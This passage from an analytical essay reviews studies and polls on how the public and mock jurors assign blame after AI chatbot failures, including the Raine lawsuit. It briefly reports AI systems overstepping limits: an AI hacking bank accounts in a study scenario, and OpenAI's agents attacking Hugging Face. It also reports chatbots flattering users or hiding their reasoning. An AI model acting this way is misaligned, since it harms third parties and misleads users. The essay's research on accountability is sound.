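Participants also rated Hexxa's reputation higher after learning that its software discriminated against women and reading its apology than before they knew anything was wrong. This is probably due to the experiment's design. Participants had known Hexxa for a few minutes and had only a bland corporate profile to judge it by, so a decent apology was the best evidence they had in its favor. A company with hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to gain a whole point on a seven-point scale by admitting a fault.

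### Blaming customers with and without sympathy

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested mirroring directly. In a preliminary study, 58 American consumers read a news report about a company's faulty chatbot, which included arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot or the developer. The participants did not agree on who was responsible.

In the main experiment, 586 American participants each read a news story about a chatbot failure at an invented airline. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Participants then read a reply in which the airline denied responsibility and blamed its customers. For half of the participants, the reply also expressed sympathy for the customers.

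| Airline's reply | Reputation when the news blamed customers | Reputation when the news blamed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Blames customers, no sympathy | 3.96 | 3.46 |
| Blames customers, with sympathy | 4.28 | 4.29 |

When the airline blamed customers without expressing sympathy, people rated it lowest if the news had blamed the airline, the chatbot or the developer. If it also expressed sympathy, its rating was about the same whatever the news had said, though still close to neutral on a seven-point scale.

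Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that sympathetic mirroring can significantly reduce reputational damage. But every participant in their experiment saw the airline blame its customers, so the results show only that blaming customers kindly is better than blaming them coldly, not that it is better than apologising or saying nothing. Choi's results suggest that an apology might have worked better than either version, but nobody has compared a sympathetic denial with an apology for the same chatbot failure.

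In its response to the Raine lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI expressed sympathy in a blog post but made the accusation of misuse in a court filing. Someone who read only the headlines about the filing saw something closer to the version without sympathy, after months of coverage that had mostly blamed the company. That was the worst combination in the airline experiment.

Explanations that blame an employee have been tested less directly. The experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) compared harm caused by an algorithm's error with harm caused by a human's. Consumers penalised the brand less when the algorithm was at fault, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021). If that applies to AI companies, xAI chose the explanation that was worse for its brand when it attributed Grok's behaviour to an unapproved edit. But an employee who made a mistake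 on the company's behalf is different from one who defied it, and a company that sells the algorithm may be hurt more by admitting that its product is faulty than by admitting to a lapse by its staff.

### Polls on who should pay

Opinion pollsters ask whom people hold responsible but don't show them any company's explanation. DOAR (2026), a litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service about suicides that follow chatbot conversations. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports a poll of voters about harmful advice, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports a poll about harm to children.

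| Poll | Proposition | Support |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | A chatbot's owner should be held responsible if the chatbot played a role in someone's suicide | About two-thirds |
| The Argument | Companies should "definitely" or "probably" be legally liable for a chatbot's advice if following it results in harm | 79% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Families should have the right to sue an AI company if its products contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child | 90% |

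A family's right to sue is unsurprisingly the most popular proposition, because agreeing with it commits a person to less than agreeing with the others. A person can support the right and still expect the family to lose. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for laws that grant this right, also mentioned children and several frightening harms in its question, which may have raised the figure further.

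All three propositions also assume that the chatbot helped cause the harm, which companies contest. They use the phrases "played a role", "resulted in" and "contributed". OpenAI's main argument in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. A juror could agree with every proposition in the table and still find for OpenAI after accepting that argument. The polls suggest that a company will struggle to persuade people that chatbot makers should never be liable, but they give little indication of how people would judge a case where causation is disputed.

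DOAR found that older people were more likely to hold the companies responsible and people who knew AI well were less likely to. These findings may partly overlap, since younger people tend to use AI more. Either way, a company's lawyers would have a reason to prefer jurors who use chatbots.

### Blaming the model, and where that blame goes

People also blame the AI, at least when a researcher offers it as a choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. The AI had chosen the harmful method, much as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But participants could rate only the AI and the user, so any who blamed the developer had no way to say so.

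People disagree about who is responsible when the company is one of the choices. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked a small group about manipulative chatbot behaviour. For a chatbot that hid its reasoning, 13 people held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. For excessive flattery, the fault OpenAI admitted to in 2025, six held the user responsible, and one participant complained of users who "just blindly trust" the model. Another said the company's disclaimer made its accountability unclear, and companies may benefit from that uncertainty.

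A court cannot order a chatbot to pay damages, so any fault jurors want to assign to it has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined where that fault goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each: a fake kidnapping, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

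The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the participants to divide the fault again without it. Where people had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. The counting method matters because removing the AI almost automatically raises the other shares. If a participant first gives the victim 10%, the company 50% and the AI 40%, removing the AI and keeping the other two in proportion raises the victim's share to about 17%. That increase could be interpreted as a shift of blame to the victim or only as a result of rescaling the shares.

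On a $100,000 loss, a rise in the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 17% would reduce their compensation by $7,000 under a comparative-fault rule like California's. In a state with the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault recovers nothing.

This gives some support to critics who object when a company calls its agent "rogue". If the word leads jurors to blame the agent, some of that blame may not pass to the company. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test any company's wording. They also wrote cases in which the victim had made a mistake, such as failing to check whether a kidnapping call was real, and pointed it out before asking about fault. Jurors might shift less blame to a victim who had not been careless.

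None of these experiments let participants blame a parent. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. The experiments therefore don't show how much people would blame parents, which matters in the teenage cases because OpenAI's terms required Adam Raine to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT.

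### Deaths, repeated failures and courtrooms

Hexxa and the airline had no history of failures, but most of the companies in the real cases did, which counts against them under Coombs's theory. Someone who read in May 2025 that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" might have remembered the unapproved edit in February. An experiment that shows people one statement about one failure can't measure how quickly an excuse loses its effect when a company repeats it.

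The harm in both experiments was also mild. One involved a biased hiring tool, which can keep someone from getting a job, and the other involved an airline's chatbot, which can spoil a trip. In neither did the company blame a child who had died. Expressing sympathy made it more acceptable for a company to blame customers for a chatbot's failure, but it might have the opposite effect after a suicide, because condolences can look insincere when the company also accuses the victim.

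Participants rated the companies minutes after reading their statements, before anyone could contradict them. In the real cases, the other side often answered quickly, as the Raines' lawyer did. Later evidence can also change how people judge a statement. Hexxa's denial would presumably have scored even worse if participants had then read an email proving that recruiters used the tool.

In the master's thesis *Crisis Communication of Big Tech Firms During AI-Related Ethical Scandals*, Myroniuk (2026) asked 389 people in Europe to rate a response based on how Google, OpenAI or Amazon had handled an earlier controversy. Amazon's response, which deflected criticism of its facial recognition software, scored lowest for trustworthiness, accountability and sincerity. OpenAI's response to its governance crisis scored highest on all three, but people also suspected it most of using ethical language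 for show. This suggests that people can approve of a statement and still distrust the motive behind it. Each company had a different scandal as well as a different strategy, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of deflecting.

These experiments are an even weaker guide to court filings, because an answer that loses OpenAI some public goodwill could still succeed if it lowers the damages. Real jurors also hear witnesses from both sides and argue with each other before deciding, whereas the mock jurors worked alone from a one-paragraph description. A real company also has to consider how a plaintiff might use an apology, a risk Hexxa did not face.

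These studies did not test several of the seven explanations: that the conversation had run too long, that the failure was rare, that the model was an old version, and that the victim had broken the terms of use.

### A better experiment

Researchers could test those explanations using statements companies have already published. A representative sample would read about a real case, such as the Raine lawsuit, with details of methods removed. Some people would see no company statement, some OpenAI's August 2025 account of weakening safeguards, and others its blog post or its court answer from November. Half of each group would also read the family's account. Everyone would then divide responsibility among the user, the parents, the company and the model, and say what they thought caused the harm.

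The study needs a group that sees no statement, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether an explanation helped the company or merely did less damage than another. Some participants should see the company's real name and others a false one, to separate the effect of the words from existing opinions of OpenAI. Researchers could also vary the grammar. Petersen and Almor (2025) did this in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* by describing the same "Dr. AI" as an agent to some readers and as an instrument to others.

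Such a study would be expensive because detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people in each group. Eight groups would need over 3,000 people, and testing whether the family's account changes the effect of a statement would take more. The researchers should also question the same people again some weeks later, after showing some of them what an investigation or a court had found. If the statement lowered the company's share of the blame only among people who never saw the family's account, the company would gain most from a statement when the family stays silent or the records stay sealed.
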